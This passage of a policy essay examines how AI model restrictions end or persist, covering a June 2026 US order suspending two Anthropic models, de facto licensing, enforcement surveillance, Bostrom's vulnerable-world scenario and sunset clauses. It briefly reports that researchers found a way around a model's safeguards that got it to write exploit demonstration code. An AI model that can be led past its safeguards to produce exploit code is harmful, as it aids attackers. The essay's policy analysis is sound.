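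In the slow cases, the restriction had become a statute, so lifting it had to wait for Congress. The US health department proposed in 1991 to drop HIV from the list of diseases that barred people from entering the country, since travellers don't spread it by casual contact. Congress responded by writing the ban into law in 1993 and did not repeal that law until 2008. The satellite controls became law after an investigation into American companies that had helped China following failed rocket launches. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts, which their customers could launch without American permission. A president who wanted to relax the controls could not do so until Congress restored that power in 2013.

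In these eight cases, restrictions ended sooner when the people who had imposed them could lift them and had something to put in their place. But a hand-picked list gives no base rate for estimating how likely the next restriction is to last. People remember rules that outlive their purpose more readily than rules that lapse on time. A list of ended restrictions also leaves out those still in force.

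For AI, repealing a restriction late can be almost as bad as never repealing it. In the two-period example, a restriction that lasts one period too long has the same value as a permanent one, because the model has no later period in which to be useful. The earlier break-even chance of 1/2 therefore applies to serious delays as well as to permanent restrictions. Open models have recently matched closed ones within about half a year, so a three-year pause like the one on virus research would outlast most of a model's useful life, though the 18-day order of June 2026 would not.

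### The order of June 2026

The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the ban to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

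Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new filter anyway, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic was itself subject to the order, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat.

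This is good evidence that a government can quickly undo a restriction on hosted access. The order applied to one company, and the department that issued it could withdraw it without a vote. Anthropic had said Fable was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", so the loss was easy to see. The new filter also let officials lift the order without conceding that it had been a mistake. A rule against publishing weights would lack some of these advantages, since people who never got to use a model don't yet know what they are missing.

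Access came back, but with new arrangements between Anthropic and the government. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards. It also promised to report significant bypasses, set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests. Some of these commitments extended cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier.

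The government's involvement in releases also outlasted the order. According to Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, observers had wondered whether Anthropic was a special case until they learned that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also awaiting approval. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave that model only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's hope that such a process would not become "the long-term default". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch on 8 July.

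An executive order of 2 June had stated that it did not create a mandatory licence for new models. An article in Just Security argued that the courts would immediately block a permit system with no basis in statute. But courts can do so only if somebody sues. Anthropic objected to the order it received but complied, and OpenAI agreed to a request.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as an involuntary preapproval system, and the Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. This informal control may be harder to end than a statute, because Congress has no text to amend and companies have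 no formal decision to challenge.

### What enforcers would have to watch

The intrusion a restriction requires depends on whether it limits hosted use, publication or the possession of copies.

| What the rule limits | Whom authorities must watch | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Use of hosted models | A few providers | Customer records and logs of use |
| Publication of weights | Developers able to train such models | Training projects and release plans |
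| Possession of copies | Anyone with a suitable drive or computer | Downloads, private file transfers, what machines are running |

A regulator can supervise a hosted model through its provider, which already knows who its customers are. This still affects privacy. For Fable, Anthropic required that customer data be kept for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. But the records are in one place, and a regulator that wants to stop the service only has to write to the provider.

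Once people have copies, no single company can carry out such an order. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To find every copy, authorities would have to inspect private storage and encrypted transfers, and if they missed one, its holder could share it with everyone else again. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all.

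Restrictions are easier to enforce while the strongest models need dozens of specialised processors. Authorities could require companies that rent out these processors to identify customers and check what they run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. These chokepoints may not last. If developers fit the same capability into a model that runs on a laptop, a government has to either abandon the restriction or start monitoring laptops.

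Limits on publication require far less surveillance than limits on possession, as long as they apply to every capable developer. If a foreign developer publishes a comparable model, a government that still wants to keep it from its citizens must control downloads. An article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access.

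### What may remain after repeal

Some remnants of enforcement are technical. To comply with the old encryption controls, American companies built deliberately weak encryption into products for export. Many programs still supported it in 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the controls. That year, researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked modern browsers and servers into using the weak encryption.

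Identity checks could persist in the same way. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they needed controls based on AI users' nationality. A company that builds such a system has little reason to dismantle it when one order ends, since another might follow.

The order also showed that a central point of control existed. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown revealed a government "kill switch" and helped Chinese developers of open models. R Street makes this point without measuring how much those developers gained, but a foreign hospital choosing a supplier now has a concrete reason to worry about American hosted models, and restoring the service does not remove that reason.

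Legal precedents can last even longer. The Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export, and withdrawing the order did not reverse that interpretation of the law. Free-speech law might limit what a government can do about published weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include the protections that speech would receive. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open models. If a court upheld a ban during an emergency, later governments would have more room to regulate them, even if the ban soon ended.

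Developers who move abroad may not return either. But not every destination would be more permissive. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that could cover open weights. If China and the developers' home country both restricted publication, the restrictions would last longer than one developer's decision to hold back. They might also be harder to lift, because each government could refuse to lift its own first. Some developers might respond by working in secret, which would leave regulators knowing less than before.

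### Bostrom's extreme case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores how far enforcement might have to go in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilization that discovers it. In one scenario, people learn an easy way to cause mass destruction with materials that anyone can obtain. If one person in a million were determined to use it, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and punishing them afterward would not save their victims.

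A state would have to stop such people before they acted. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

Bostrom told the student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It identifies what a general defence against such technologies would require and leaves open whether that defence would be worth its dangers. He does argue that waiting for a clear threat could be a mistake, because a reliable surveillance system would take years to build and a threat might become clear only days ahead. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly unused.

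That is an option argument for surveillance, and it has the same weakness that critics find in premise 2. Bostrom acknowledges that a system on standby could become "turnkey totalitarianism" if the wrong people gained control. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

No published model is known to be close to a black ball. If a new model were, Bostrom's scenario would support restricting it before publication, when authorities need to supervise only a few developers. After publication, a frightened government might try to monitor everyone. Concern about intrusive enforcement is therefore a reason to act early against the most extreme dangers. For lesser dangers, such as a modest increase in ordinary cybercrime, a system able to find every copy of a model could easily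 do more harm than the model itself.

### Whether the remedies would hold

Supporters of restriction can answer that a well-designed rule need not become permanent. It can include a sunset clause, for example, which makes it expire on a set date unless renewed. Suppose that Congress has a 10% chance of passing any law on a particular AI rule in a given year. Without a sunset clause, the rule has at least a 90% chance of surviving the year. If it expires at the end of the year unless Congress renews it, its chance of surviving is at most 10%. Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

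Sunset clauses are much less effective when renewal is easy. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one over Iran every year since 1979. The law behind most American export controls lapsed in August 2001, but presidents kept the controls running under emergency powers until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. A sunset clause for AI restrictions would need to require a vote for renewal and stop officials from continuing the same restriction under another power.

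Outside review more directly addresses officials' fear of blame, because a reviewer can share responsibility for lifting a rule. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Review would help only if the reviewers could see the evidence and decide within weeks. In June the government initially gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, later examined the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extraordinarily strong. But CAISI was not an outside reviewer, because it is part of the department that had issued the order.

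Narrow triggers can keep a rule from spreading to harmless models. The supersonic ban shows the danger of regulating a stand-in for the harm, and a limit based on the computing power used in training would have a similar flaw. Defining "frontier" models as those that match or exceed the current best is no better, because some model will always meet that definition. A trigger based on a measured ability, such as how much a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, follows the harm more closely. Regulators would still have to raise the threshold as defences improved, and fear of blame would discourage them from doing so.

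Of the remedies, compulsory testing before release best fits premise 3, because it produces the evidence for ending the hold. Its main weakness is the difficulty of setting the pass mark. Anthropic argued in June that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. A cautious official could also stop releases by adding tests or asking for more time. A deadline would prevent this by letting the developer go ahead if the regulator had not objected within, say, 60 days.

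Deadlines and sunset clauses protect against permanent restriction by allowing release if nobody acts. This is a small risk for a hosted model, since the regulator can intervene later. But if an overworked regulator missed its deadline on an open-weight model, a dangerous model could be released irreversibly. Similarly, a legislature could reinstate an expired restriction the following month, but people would already have copies of the weights.
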